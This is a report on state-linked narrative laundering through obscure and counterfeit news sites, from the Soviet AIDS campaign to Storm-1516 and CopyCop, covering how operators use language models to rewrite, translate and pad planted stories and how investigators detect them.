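# Detecting AI-assisted narrative laundering through little-known news sites

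## How a planted story acquires a respectable source

Narrative laundering, also called information laundering, means moving a story from a source that people would distrust to one they trust, in order to hide its origin. A government that wants to damage a rival may find that few people abroad believe its own broadcasters. It can instead place the story in an obscure newspaper, on a website that looks like local news, or in a video by an apparent eyewitness, then wait for others to repeat it or pay them to. By the time a politician or a large outlet picks the story up, it is attributed to someone other than the government. Such campaigns are a type of influence operation, an organised effort, here by or for a state, to shape opinion while hiding who is behind it.

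Small news sites are useful for planting stories because they look like journalism and few outsiders examine them. Language models have made it easy to fill such sites with articles, and researchers now use software to look for the planted stories.

A claim is a single factual statement that someone could check, such as that Ukraine's first lady spent $1.1 million at a New York jeweller's. A narrative is a recurring account that links many claims and assigns blame, such as that Ukraine's leaders steal the aid that Western taxpayers send. A narrative can rest on true claims, and it can persist after the false ones are debunked.

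### Three stages, and a comparison with money

*Infektion's Evolution* (Linvill and Warren, 2023), a Clemson University report, divides narrative laundering into three stages. Placement is the story's first publication. In layering, intermediaries repeat the story, moving it from its origin towards more credible sources. In integration, trusted sources endorse the story and ordinary people spread it widely.

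The names come from the study of money laundering. *The Russian Propaganda Nesting Doll* (Schafer, Benzoni and colleagues, 2024), a study of websites that republish the Russian state broadcaster RT, explains the comparison. Dirty money enters the financial system, moves between banks until nobody can see who owns it, and ends up in an asset that yields clean-looking income. The comparison holds in that each transfer, whether of money or of a story, adds another respectable name between it and its origin.

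The comparison with money laundering fails in other respects. A story is copied rather than moved, and the first copy often stays online where an investigator can find it. A criminal wants the laundered money back, which gives the police a beneficiary to look for, but whoever plants a story prefers that strangers adopt it and repeat it for their own reasons. Laundered money also buys as much as honest money, whereas a false story stays false however good its latest citation, so a fact-checker can refute it without knowing who started it. Refutation may not achieve much, though. Linvill and Warren quote an earlier study of laundered stories by Kirill Meleshevich and Bret Schafer: "whether the news itself holds up to closer scrutiny is almost irrelevant."

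### The AIDS story, 1983 to 1987

The usual textbook case is the Soviet campaign to blame the United States for AIDS, which most accounts call Operation Infektion. The historians Douglas Selvage and Christopher Nehring, in the Wilson Center's *Operation "Denver"*, point out that the East German security service, the Stasi, registered it as "Denver". They did not find "Infektion" in the Bulgarian or East German files on AIDS. The name comes from a former Stasi officer whose office had no direct part in the campaign.

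The story was planted in July 1983, when *Patriot*, an Indian newspaper that the KGB had created some years earlier, printed a front-page letter from an anonymous "well-known American scientist and anthropologist". The letter claimed that the Pentagon had developed the AIDS germ at Fort Detrick, an army research site in Maryland, and that similar experiments in Pakistan could bring the disease to India. Much of the text was accurate. The historian Thomas Rid, quoted in East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023), estimated that about 20 per cent of it was forged. Readers could not tell who had written the letter, and researchers can only guess what the editors knew, because they have never had access to the KGB's foreign intelligence archive. Even the KGB's authorship is a strong inference, since the earliest conclusive document on the campaign dates from two years later.

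The letter had little effect at first. Then, on 7 September 1985, the KGB cabled Bulgarian state security to ask for help in spreading the theory. It said that the press of developing countries, "in particular India", had already cited facts that implicated the Pentagon, by which it meant the *Patriot* letter. On 30 October the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* ran an article, "Panic in the West", that cited *Patriot* in support. The fact-checkers at Myth Detector note that its author, Valentin Zapevalov, never mentioned the anonymous letter. Soviet readers therefore saw the claim as an Indian newspaper's report.

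A scientific version followed. Jakob Segal, a retired biologist in East Germany, and his wife Lilli, also a scientist, argued that American military researchers had built HIV from two other viruses. A brochure with their study reached delegates and journalists at the summit of the Non-Aligned Movement in Harare in August and September 1986. It is much harder here to establish who knew what. A Stasi officer had listed one or both of the Segals as "contact persons", a category that did not require them to know whom they were dealing with. Selvage and Nehring think that Jakob Segal probably knew or could have guessed. Segal always said that he had begun the research unprompted. About 90 per cent of the files of the Stasi's foreign branch disappeared in 1989 and 1990, so historians may never settle the question. The African journalists who reported the study had two named scientists to cite,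 and many of their readers preferred its thesis to the correct one, that HIV had originated in Africa.

Integration began in October 1986, when the *Sunday Express*, a British tabloid, became the first major Western outlet to run a story based on Segal's claims. On 30 March 1987 the theory reached the CBS Evening News, and Schafer and colleagues present that broadcast as the end of the laundering chain. It is an imperfect example, because the broadcast attributed the charge to Moscow. According to East Carolina University, CBS was relaying an Associated Press summary of Soviet allegations. Selvage, in an interview for The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, likewise says the anchor, Dan Rather, reported the Soviets' accusations without asking the American government for a response. Viewers were not told that Soviet intelligence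 had helped to manufacture the evidence Moscow was citing.

Seven months later, the Soviets backed down. Secretary of State George Shultz confronted Mikhail Gorbachev about the campaign on 23 October 1987, and within a week *Izvestiya*, a major Soviet newspaper, printed an article in which two Soviet scientists denied that AIDS was man-made. Russia's intelligence service acknowledged the KGB's role in 1992.

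### A jeweller's receipt, 2023

*Patriot*'s letter took more than three and a half years to reach American television, while the story that Linvill and Warren follow reached millions of screens in less than a week.

On 30 September 2023 a YouTube account with no other posts published a video of a woman who said she was a former intern at Cartier in New York. She claimed that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had spent $1.1 million there and then insisted that the shop dismiss her. The video showed a receipt just long enough for viewers to take a clear screenshot. Only the people behind the video could have known who the woman was until a week later, when the Italian news site *Open* identified her as a student and salon manager in Saint Petersburg who had never worked for Cartier.

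Layering began on 2 October with NetAfrique, a French-language site in Burkina Faso. Within hours at least four more African sites had versions, all with the video as their only evidence. The first in English appeared in *The Nation*, a Nigerian paper, which listed it among its "sponsored content", a label that nobody arriving from social media would see. Someone at *The Nation* probably knew that a customer had paid, but not necessarily who the customer was. Graphika's *Umbrae Ex Machina* describes how the same operation invented journalists who posed as African and West Asian reporters, so an editor may have taken the customer for a freelance journalist. Payment of this kind is routine in other Russian operations. Forbidden Stories' *Propaganda Machine*, based on internal Russian documents, reports payments of up to $600 for journalists and outlets in Benin and $2,500 in Argentina.

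On 3 October an X account called Woke Martin, whose 306 followers were all empty shells, pasted the story about a dozen times into replies to right-leaning influencers. One of them, Lord Bebo, posted a thread the next day that drew nearly 750,000 views. Over 4 and 5 October more than three dozen Russian news outlets ran the story and credited *The Nation*, and the Russian embassy in London posted a link to *The Nation*'s version. Another X account, in a post that reached more than a million viewers, gave the source only as "The Nation", which an American could easily have taken for the New York magazine of that name. Linvill and Warren believe that most of the influencers who spread this and similar stories were "likely unknowing dupes". They report no interviews to support that judgement, and they could not establish what the embassy's staff knew either.

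In the final stage, integration, the operators could not expect an established newspaper to endorse the story, because mainstream Western media were already fact-checking it by 5 October. They already had a substitute in DC Weekly, a website made to look like a Washington newspaper and filled at the time with Fox News articles that a language model had rewritten. Linvill and Warren call this "constructed integration". DC Weekly published its version on 3 October, before most of the layering had happened, which suggests that the three stages are best understood as tasks that operators can do in any order. Constructed integration also fits the definition of integration poorly, because a counterfeit newspaper only resembles a trusted source. On a strict reading, the story achieved integration only among ordinary X users, who shared it in English well over 20,000 times.

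Another of the twelve fabricated stories in the Clemson report alleged that President Zelensky had used proxies to buy two yachts worth $75 million. It went from a YouTube video through sites in Ireland and Senegal to DC Weekly on 24 November 2023. Spectrum News 13 (2024) reported that, according to the brokers, both yachts were still for sale. The historian Timothy Snyder (2024) told the House of Representatives in written testimony that Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene had spread the story and that JD Vance, then a senator, had used it to justify opposing aid. Vance had asked in an interview why Americans should see Social Security cut: "So that one of Zelenskyy’s ministers can buy a bigger yacht?" He later said he had meant Ukrainian corruption in general.

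That defence is difficult to refute. His sentence cites no outlet and changes the president to a minister. The claim has become part of the general narrative, and a listener has no source to check. *Storm-1516*, by EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, describes Western politicians as repeating such stories "unwittingly or opportunistically", and outsiders can't tell which.

### Practices that resemble laundering

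Much ordinary journalism follows the same pattern. Thousands of outlets print Associated Press copy, but they credit the agency, which is responsible for the text. Syndication can still spread a planted article widely. Vanguard's *AI ‘expert’ exposed* describes how articles under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, an analyst who did not exist, ran at one of South Africa's largest media groups and then spread by syndication to other African outlets and to MSN. Whoever planted them had to fool or pay only the first editor in that chain.

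Marketers have a technique called "trading up the chain", a phrase the writer Ryan Holiday popularized. They get an item onto a small blog, let a larger one quote it, and use that quotation to interest a newspaper. This works the same way as layering, though the client is usually a company and the item may well be accurate. If the marketer also hides his own part, it seems fair to call the result laundering, even though no state is involved.

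Unlike a planted story, an honest error spreads without anyone planning it. A reporter misreads a document, others copy the mistake, and anyone can follow the citations back to its source. Writers have differed on whether "information laundering" has to be deliberate. Adam Klein's 2012 theory described fringe ideas drifting into the mainstream with nobody directing them, but Linvill and Warren note that later writers tied the term to deliberate campaigns.

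The most delicate distinction is between people who spread a story for a foreign government and people who agree with it on their own account. In 1983 some gay Americans were already accusing their government of having made the AIDS virus. Some Black Americans came to similar theories, and they had good reason to suspect public doctors. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service observed untreated syphilis in Black sharecroppers for four decades, withholding penicillin even after it was known to work. According to Selvage, the KGB picked up such theories and added the location, Fort Detrick. He and Nehring therefore suggest that a mention of Fort Detrick in a conspiracy theory points to at least an indirect KGB influence. The place name can help trace where a claim came from, but it doesn't show the loyalties of the person who repeats it. Lyndon LaRouche, a perennial presidential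 candidate, for example, promoted a Fort Detrick theory in which the culprits were Soviet infiltrators. A 2006 study that Linvill and Warren cite found that as many as a quarter of Black Americans believed that AIDS came from a government laboratory, but the figure doesn't show how much of that belief was due to the KGB and how much to the distrust caused by Tuskegee.

### Hard cases

A state can steal a genuine document and release it through a front. Linvill and Warren cite one such case as an example of placement by fake accounts: the Russian campaign to publicise emails hacked from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. The emails were real, yet Linvill and Warren define laundering as concealing the source of "false or misleading information". The case still counts as laundering if the hidden origin is what matters, since people might have read the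 emails differently had they known that an intelligence service chose which ones to release, and when. Official definitions can be narrower. Viginum, the French state's service for detecting foreign digital interference, lists manifestly inaccurate or misleading content among its criteria, along with artificial or automated spread, foreign involvement and potential harm to the nation's fundamental interests. A true document, honestly presented, would seem not to meet the first of these.

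By contrast, some small sites reprint RT and openly credit it. Schafer and colleagues admit to taking "some liberties" with the term "laundering", since the origin of state propaganda is often plain, and they grant that sites which credit RT could claim to do nothing worse than outlets that republish Associated Press stories. They also concede that their methods cannot determine intent and that the term fits some of their cases better than others. They still use it because readers may not realise that an article came from RT, because reposting is the only way RT can reach some audiences where it is banned, and because RT benefits when its message spreads without its brand.

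Reprinting RT's articles on another site involves concealment only if readers may miss where they came from. The reprints would help RT get round a ban just as much if the site printed RT's logo on every page. A reprint with clear credit is better described as open redistribution, but it can become the first step of laundering if the next site copies the article and drops the credit.

Arguments about such cases often confuse three independent questions: whether the story is false, whether someone has hidden its source, and whether a state is behind it.

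| Case | Is it false? | Is the source hidden? | Is a state behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartier receipt | Yes | Yes | Very probably Russia |
| Podesta emails | No | Yes | Russia |
| Site that reprints RT with credit | Depends on the article | No | Russia funds RT; the site may have no tie |
| Item that a marketer seeds on a blog | Depends on the item | Often | No |
| Americans who blamed their government for AIDS in 1983 | Yes | No | No |

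Each question also requires different evidence. To test a claim, fact-checkers need evidence about what it describes. Finding a hidden source requires provenance evidence, such as copied text or a site's registration records. Attribution, which means identifying who is responsible, also requires evidence about people and payments, and it often remains incomplete long after the other two questions are answered.

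The Cartier and yacht stories show how long it can take to identify who is behind an operation. In 2023 Linvill and Warren could call the network Russia-affiliated, partly because DC Weekly had shared a server address with websites of John Mark Dougan, a former Florida police officer who had fled to Russia. Two years later SGDSN, the French defence and security secretariat that includes Viginum, published a study of 77 operations, including the yacht story, by a group Microsoft had named Storm-1516. The study confirmed Dougan's involvement and described a suspected officer of Unit 29155 of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, whom others had publicly accused of financing and coordinating the group. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) adds that Microsoft considers Storm-1516 a likely offshoot of the Internet Research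 Agency, the former Saint Petersburg troll farm. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, the GRU unit paid for Storm-1516's servers and AI tools. These accounts all attribute the operations to Russia but differ on which Russian actors were central.

### How to read a detector's score

Software does much of the searching for planted stories, and a few standard measures describe how well it works. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 articles are planted, a base rate of 5 per cent, and that a program flags 60 articles, 40 of them planted and 20 innocent. Its precision, the share of flagged articles that are planted, is 40 of 60, or 67 per cent. Its recall, the share of planted articles that it flags, is 40 of 50, or 80 per cent. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.73,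 where 1 is perfect. Its false-positive rate, the share of innocent articles that it flags, is 20 of 950, or about 2 per cent.

Many of these programs compare texts using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, computed so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings even if they share few words.

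## The news sites that carry planted stories

The people behind the Cartier story used a real African news site, paid space in a Nigerian newspaper and the counterfeit DC Weekly. Most sites that carry planted stories are low-visibility outlets, meaning news sites with small audiences and little outside scrutiny. People who plant stories use some sites for first publication, others for a borrowed name or to spread many copies, and a few for their audience.

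### Invented newspapers

DC Weekly belonged to CopyCop, a group of fake news sites that John Mark Dougan, the former Florida police officer, runs from Moscow. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by Recorded Future, an American company that sells monitoring of such networks, gives the fullest count. The company's analysts found at least 200 new sites in 2025, in addition to 94 they had reported before Germany's election that February, and put the year's total at about 300. Nearly all pose as local or national outlets that never existed, such as Silver City News and Courrier France 24. One cluster poses as a fact-checking organisation called Truefact and publishes in Swahili, Turkish and Ukrainian, among other languages. On some of its pages, the operators left the design template's masthead, "The World Times", in place.

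The operators keep many of these sites in reserve. They registered all 35 of the American ones on 29 January 2025 and almost certainly hosted them on a single server. By September, only six had carried a planted story or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 published real news rewritten by a language model. This filler costs little to produce, and a visitor who comes to read a planted story also finds an archive of harmless articles, with sections on entertainment and technology.

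Fake sites can also cite one another. On 27 June 2025, a website impersonating Armenia's Green Party accused Orano, a French nuclear company, of colluding with Washington to bury nuclear waste in an Armenian national park. It cited "French media reports" and linked to an article that Courrier France 24 had published two days earlier. DFRLab's *How a forged France 24 report fueled a radioactive lie* (2025) traces the hoax across fringe websites, sites that impersonated news media and a network of false accounts on X. An Armenian who checked the citation would have found what looked like a French news site, and could have discovered that the same people ran both sites only by investigating further.

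The figure of 300 sites needs some care because in March 2025 the operators began hosting copies of their French sites at second addresses, probably so that a site would survive if it lost the first. Recorded Future lists about 140 French sites, but more than 30 are such copies, so there are closer to 100 distinct French titles.

Chinese companies have built similar sites as a business. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, traced at least 123 sites posing as local news outlets in 30 countries to a public relations firm in Shenzhen (*Paperwall*, 2024). The sites mixed commercial press releases and copied local news with articles that favoured Beijing. According to Newsweek (2026), Graphika, a company that investigates influence operations for clients, dates the technique to 2022 and suspects "deep ties" between China's state propagandists and its private sector. *China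 y la guerra por la opinión pública* (Pérez Izquierdo, 2026) describes another Chinese network, "Glass Onion", whose many domains share templates. When a marketing firm runs the sites, outsiders find it hard to tell whether a government or an ordinary client paid for an article.

Iran's known efforts are smaller. In August 2024 Microsoft reported that an Iranian group it called Storm-2035 was running four sites aimed at American voters, including Nio Thinker for the left and Savannah Time for conservatives. A network that served Indian interests had more outlets than CopyCop. In *Indian Chronicles* (2020), the Brussels research group EU DisinfoLab counted more than 750 fake outlets, covering 119 countries, that had promoted India and attacked Pakistan over 15 years. It traced them to a business group in Delhi but did not show that India's government was in charge.

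### Storm-1516 and CopyCop

Journalists and researchers often treat the names Storm-1516 and CopyCop as interchangeable. Recorded Future's report says CopyCop is "also known as Storm-1516", and Euronews (2025) attributed the French sites to Storm-1516. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, uses Storm-1516 as the name for actors, fake websites and anonymous influencers together.

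The two names began as labels for different things. Linvill and Warren noticed a series of staged videos in late 2023, and the following April Microsoft named the group behind them Storm-1516. Microsoft uses "Storm" with a number as a provisional label for an emerging group. According to YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026), an article on a small campaigning site, Microsoft has since renamed the group Neva Flood because it now considers the group a Russian state actor. Recorded Future, meanwhile, was tracking the websites.

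The names are clearer if Storm-1516 means the people who invent the stories, stage the videos and get them circulated, and CopyCop means Dougan's websites, which host many of the results. The two overlap only partly, since the Cartier story ran in African outlets that Dougan did not own, and most of the American CopyCop sites had never carried a planted story. The distinction also matters for counting, because the 77 operations that SGDSN analysed are stories, while Recorded Future's figure of 300 refers to websites.

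Several bodies attribute this activity to Russia, though their findings are less independent than they may appear. In December 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE), a Moscow think tank founded by the nationalist philosopher Alexander Dugin. The Treasury said the GRU had paid for the centre's AI server and for a network of at least 100 fake news sites. YAC News reports that Britain sanctioned the centre a year later for coordinating support for Storm-1516.

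| Body | Whom it names | What it offers as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Linvill and Warren | A Russia-affiliated network | A server address that DC Weekly shared with Dougan's other sites |
| Recorded Future | Dougan, "very likely", with support from the CGE and the GRU | Its own hosting and registration records for Dougan; the Treasury and *The Washington Post* for the other two |
| US Treasury | The CGE, with money from the GRU | A sanctions notice, without the underlying intelligence |
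| SGDSN | Dougan, and a suspected officer of GRU Unit 29155 | Its analysis of 77 operations; for the officer, earlier public accusations |

Anyone who can look up hosting records can check much of the case against Dougan. The case against the GRU may well be right, but outsiders have to take more of it on trust because it depends on government statements and on documents that a European intelligence service obtained and *The Washington Post* reviewed.

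### The Senate videos of October 2026

Storm-1516 was probably also responsible for fabricated videos about Democratic candidates for the US Senate, which appeared shortly before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes two of them. The first was styled as a newscast and attributed allegations against Sherrod Brown, the candidate in Ohio, to a woman who had once been his intern. She told the Associated Press that the claims were "completely made up". In the second, a man speaking to the camera claimed to be a former pupil of James Talarico, the candidate in Texas. The real former pupil whose name he used said he was not the man in the video, according to Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026).

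Lead Stories also examined a third video, which looked like a report by WABI, a television station in Maine. It claimed that Troy Jackson, the Democratic nominee there, had threatened to cut his staff in half with an axe. The station's general manager said that WABI had not produced or aired the video, and a detection service rated the audio 99.1 per cent likely to be AI-generated.

Linvill connected the Brown and Talarico videos to Storm-1516 because the accounts that shared them had also shared the group's earlier material. The videos also resembled the group's 2024 fabrications about Kamala Harris and Tim Walz. Shared accounts are good evidence that videos were distributed through the same channel, but weaker evidence of who made them, since the same accounts could share videos from several producers. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for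 Democrats* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, separately told Politico that Russia was running a campaign to discredit candidates for Congress. The federal cybersecurity agency, which had publicly identified some Russian fakes in past elections, did not answer the Associated Press's request for comment. X removed the first posts and suspended the accounts behind them, but copies remained online, some with hundreds of shares.

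### Clones of real newspapers

WABI already had an audience that recognised its name, whereas the makers of an invented newspaper have to fake one. Operators can also exploit that recognition by copying a real newspaper's entire website. In 2022 EU DisinfoLab named a Russian campaign Doppelgänger after it had copied at least 17 news outlets, including *Bild*, *Der Spiegel* and *The Guardian*. Each clone used the original's design and a very similar web address, and its other links led to the genuine site, so a reader saw one false article on what looked like a familiar site.

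A clone saves its operators the work of layering, because the story appears under a trusted name from the start. However, the real newspaper can deny publishing the article as soon as it finds out, and it has legal rights to its name. In September 2024, the US Justice Department seized 32 Doppelgänger domains, partly on trademark grounds.

The evidence about who runs Doppelgänger is unusually direct. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation for the Russian exile outlet The Insider, draws on hacked correspondence between Russia's Presidential Administration and a contractor, the Agency for Social Design. It describes a team of hundreds, set up in 2022 under the senior Kremlin official Sergei Kiriyenko and the public relations specialist Ilya Gambashidze. It concludes that the team has had "more failures than successes".

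Internal documents can mislead too. The agency compiled a folder of press coverage of "the work of the Doppelgänger group" for the Presidential Administration and included the story of Zelensky's yachts. Lyndell therefore attributes the story to Doppelgänger, while SGDSN and the Clemson researchers attribute it to Storm-1516. Doppelgänger and Storm-1516 may have cooperated, but the agency, as a contractor, also had an obvious reason to claim someone else's success to the officials it answered to.

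Operators now often imitate a news report without copying the website. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports that Russian impersonation of Western news brands rose 850 per cent in a year. The underlying count, according to Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026), is at least 906 fake reports that NewsGuard's analysts found between March 2023 and September 2026, under the names of outlets in 21 countries. Euronews was the most frequent victim, with 82. NewsGuard, which sells misinformation monitoring, can count only the fakes its analysts find, so some of the increase may come from more searching.

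Fake copies of real news sites still appear. In November 2026 Lead Stories exposed a copy of the French site *Frontières* that carried a bogus interview in which five migrants accused allies of the politician Raphaël Glucksmann of ordering riots. CopyCop's operators also occasionally clone sites. On 22 July 2025 they registered an address for a counterfeit France Télévisions site, and two days later used it to claim that France had sold its controlling stake in the energy company EDF to a Ukrainian deputy prime minister.

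Operators aligned with Iran were using clones well before Doppelgänger. Citizen Lab's *Burned After Reading* (2019) describes 72 lookalike domains. It reports that once other people had picked up a false article, the operators deleted it and redirected visitors to the genuine newspaper's site. This tactic suits laundering particularly well because the story continued to circulate, but anyone who followed the link could no longer see the fake.

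### Mass republishers

The Pravda network publishes no original articles. Its sites copy posts in bulk from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels and official websites. Viginum (2024) exposed the network under the name Portal Kombat. It found that the operators chose pro-Russian sources to suit each target area, automated the copying on a huge scale and designed the sites to rank well in search engines. Viginum linked the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea that the European Union sanctioned in July 2025.

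The best figures come from CheckFirst, a company that publishes daily totals for free and sells the full archive. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026) reports that by 28 October 2026 the company had collected 15,046,455 articles from 88 websites in 47 languages, going back to June 2023. The English-language hub accounted for 2.4 million of them. The Russian state news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti were among the sources the sites copied most.

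Neither exposure nor sanctions has stopped the network, but its output seems steady. CheckFirst counted 6.8 million articles in 2025, or about 18,600 a day, and 5.2 million in the first ten months of 2026, or about 17,300 a day. The company describes the network as still growing, and its dataset has more than doubled from 7 million articles, but part of that increase comes from older articles that its previous collection had missed.

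These sites repeat planted stories, which can reach them through other intermediaries. In June 2025, Silver City News and another CopyCop site published an "exclusive" about a huge Russian attack that was supposedly coming. Recorded Future then found the story on the Slovenian channel of InfoDefense, another Russian network, and after that on Pravda's Balkan site. Few people may read any one copy, but together the copies give a search engine or chatbot several apparent sources for one invented story.

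### Undeclared fronts of a state body

A state broadcaster can publish under other names. In August 2025 Graphika identified 11 websites that ran AI-generated summaries and translations, in English, French, Spanish and Vietnamese, of material from China Global Television Network (CGTN), China's state-run international broadcaster. The sites presented the articles as their own, though the publication times matched CGTN's schedule to the minute. Graphika found that the domains were registered in China but could not establish who ran the sites.

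Viginum went further on 4 June 2026, when it named 13 sites and said that CGTN managed them internally. The news site Domino Theory, relaying *Le Monde*'s account, reports that the administrator of one French-language site, Actu Méridien, had left a login trace that identified him as a senior project manager at CGTN's digital arm. Viginum also found that the site had a hidden page modelled on CGTN's own. This is strong evidence about Actu Méridien, but the case for the other sites depends more on how closely they resemble one another. *Le Monde* called the operation a failure. The operation's most popular social media posts drew nearly 40 per cent of their likes from users in Burundi who mainly follow Chinese content.

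The United States has run fronts as well. *Unheard Voice* (2022), by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, examined accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed for covertly promoting American interests, mainly in Central Asia and the Middle East. Some posed as independent media, including Intergazeta, which copied material from Meduza and the BBC's Russian service. Meta later linked the accounts it had removed to people associated with the US military. The covert accounts had little more success than CGTN's fronts, since only 19 per cent of them had more than 1,000 followers.

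The same accounts also shared articles from news sites that the US military sponsored more openly. Caravanserai, which covered Central Asia, stated on its "About" page that US Central Command sponsored it. This formally makes it a declared outlet, although a reader who followed a link to a single article would probably not have known about the sponsorship.

### Genuine outlets

Genuine outlets have readers who chose to visit them, and some also have a reputation to lose. These outlets may repeat a planted story because they were paid, because they agree with it, or because nobody checked whether it was true.

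In a case from July 2025, at least one of the people who spread a planted story knew its source. The Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded, published an invented investigation accusing Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, of preparing to interfere in her country's parliamentary election. Because some social media platforms limit the visibility of links to the foundation's own site, Lucas Leiroz, who writes for the foundation, republished the piece in *Veterans Today*, an American website that had served this purpose before. He also supplied a French version with a link to Truefact. Influencers who regularly promote CopyCop stories then shared another copy from the London Times, a site which is not the British newspaper. Two of them posted identical wording within 20 minutes of each other.

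Leiroz clearly knew where the article came from, but Recorded Future offers no evidence of what the editors of *Veterans Today* knew. An outlet can publish the same page whether it joined in the deception or failed to check the source. This makes genuine outlets the hardest type to deal with. Unlike blocking an invented newspaper, which removes no real journalism, blocking a partisan website also removes articles that express its contributors' honest beliefs.

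### Why small sites are useful

A false report in a large newspaper draws attention from rivals, lawyers and fact-checkers within hours, but Recorded Future was the first to publicly report most of CopyCop's 200 new sites, months after they were registered. Small sites are also cheap to set up, since a domain name typically costs ten or twenty dollars a year and the publishing software is free. CopyCop's operators needed only 43 throwaway email addresses to register clusters of French sites.

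A local-sounding name gives a site trust that its operators have not earned. Pew Research Center surveys have repeatedly found that Americans trust local news organisations more than national ones. More than a third of American newspapers have closed since 2005, while new local sites have opened, so few readers know offhand whether a place has a paper called Silver City News.

Operators can also replace small sites quickly. Two of the Truefact addresses began as copies of sites that CopyCop had used during France's 2024 election. An invented newspaper has no loyal readers, so losing its address costs the operators only a few dollars, whereas a real newspaper would lose its readers and much of its income. Blocking individual domains therefore achieves much less than finding the server, supplier or funder behind them.

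### What investigators look for

Most of the public evidence about these sites comes from governments and researchers in Western countries, and from companies with Western customers. VIGINUM looks for foreign operations that affect France. Recorded Future acknowledges that researchers pay more attention to operations against large NATO members such as the United States, France and Germany, and warns that Russian networks can do serious harm in countries that get less scrutiny. Governments also hold material back. VIGINUM says its overview of three years of Russian operations is not meant to include everything it knows.

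Investigators also look mainly for operations by certain states. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory noted in 2022 that studies of influence operations had focused overwhelmingly on Russia, China and Iran. They could study the pro-American accounts because Twitter and Meta had removed them and shared data. The Indian network that EU DisinfoLab exposed had operated for 15 years before anyone described it in full. Counting exposed networks is therefore a poor way to rank states by how much of this they do, although the evidence that Russia runs many of these sites is strong.

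The known cases are also skewed toward careless operators. CGTN's project manager left his login trace on a public website, and CopyCop's operators published a language model's comments on its own rewriting at the end of a Silver City News "exclusive". Investigators might miss an operator who avoided such mistakes and published in a language few of them read.

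## What AI changes for the operators

The language model whose comments appeared in Silver City News was being used for a routine task, rewriting someone else's article. Operators also use models to choose what to copy, translate it, invent reporters, and fill a site with ordinary news so that a planted story doesn't stand out. People still write many of the planted stories. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) distinguishes CopyCop's machine-written articles, which hardly anyone shared, from its "likely human-crafted" attacks on politicians, which other Russian networks spread.

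### The jobs a model does

Operators of a fake newspaper have to find suitable articles every day. At DC Weekly, the counterfeit Washington paper, an AI model helped by scoring them. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) reports that some published articles accidentally included these scores and the model's reasons for them. The model gave a score of 75 to a Fox News article about alleged abuses at the Internal Revenue Service, partly because the allegations could affect public trust in government. It also gave 75 to an article about a threat to police officers. Presumably the operators published the articles that scored highest, but outsiders don't know whether software or a person made the final choice.

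AI rewriting lets operators use sources that don't share their politics. Without a model, someone who wants articles hostile to NATO has to write them or copy them from a site that already takes that view. With a model, they can change the tone of a neutral report. Some of DC Weekly's instructions to its model are known because the output repeated them in notes below the articles. One note referred to a context that "favors Republicans and Trump while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light". A model can also produce several versions of the same article. In May 2024 two CopyCop sites, Flyover Beacon and Harrisburg Chronicle, ran an *Epoch Times* story the day after it appeared, each with its own headline and text.

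Translation gives operators more readers as well as more sources. *Falsos Amigos* (Fulde-Hardy, 2025) reports that the CGTN fronts, for example, worked only from the broadcaster's English-language articles, and that 16 social media accounts promoted their versions. The operation was not very polished. Graphika found that one of the 11 sites contained only the "Hello world!" page that comes with new publishing software.

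OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, with no evident link to a state, that used ChatGPT to translate articles and supply filler. Its members defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian whom Argentine authorities had arrested as an alleged cult leader. They translated articles about him from Russian into Argentine Spanish, and regional news sites in Argentina appear to have published some of them. They also set up Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets, where they posted short general news items as filler alongside the Rudnev articles. According to Facebook's records, people in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan managed the pages.

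Operators can invent reporters with almost no effort when a model writes the biographies. By June 2024, Recorded Future had counted more than 1,000 author profiles on 120 new CopyCop sites. Operators don't need such profiles to publish on sites they own. It is harder to get an invented reporter's work published by real editors, because they have to find the articles good enough to print.

Operators did all of this before they had language models. DC Weekly offers an unusual chance to measure how much AI adds, because its operators started using a model partway through and kept publishing on the same site.

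### DC Weekly before and after the switch

The Clemson researchers identified DC Weekly as part of a Russian operation before the BBC exposed it in December 2023. In the interval, they downloaded a nearly complete record of its posts through the site's own publishing software. Wack and colleagues analysed the 22,889 articles the site published from April to November 2023, an average of about 94 a day.

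Until 20 September, every article was a word-for-word copy from one of a few other sites, mainly RT and The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site. The operators changed little beyond replacing the original outlet's name with DC Weekly's. From that day, searches for phrases from the articles found nothing. The researchers could still match many of them to articles from Fox News or Russian state media, because they had the same facts, quotations and pictures and came out on the same day. One article from the first day even carried the notice "This article has been generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model". (The study also gives the date of the change as "on or near the 23rd", but three days make little difference over eight months.)

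After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the busier part of the earlier period.

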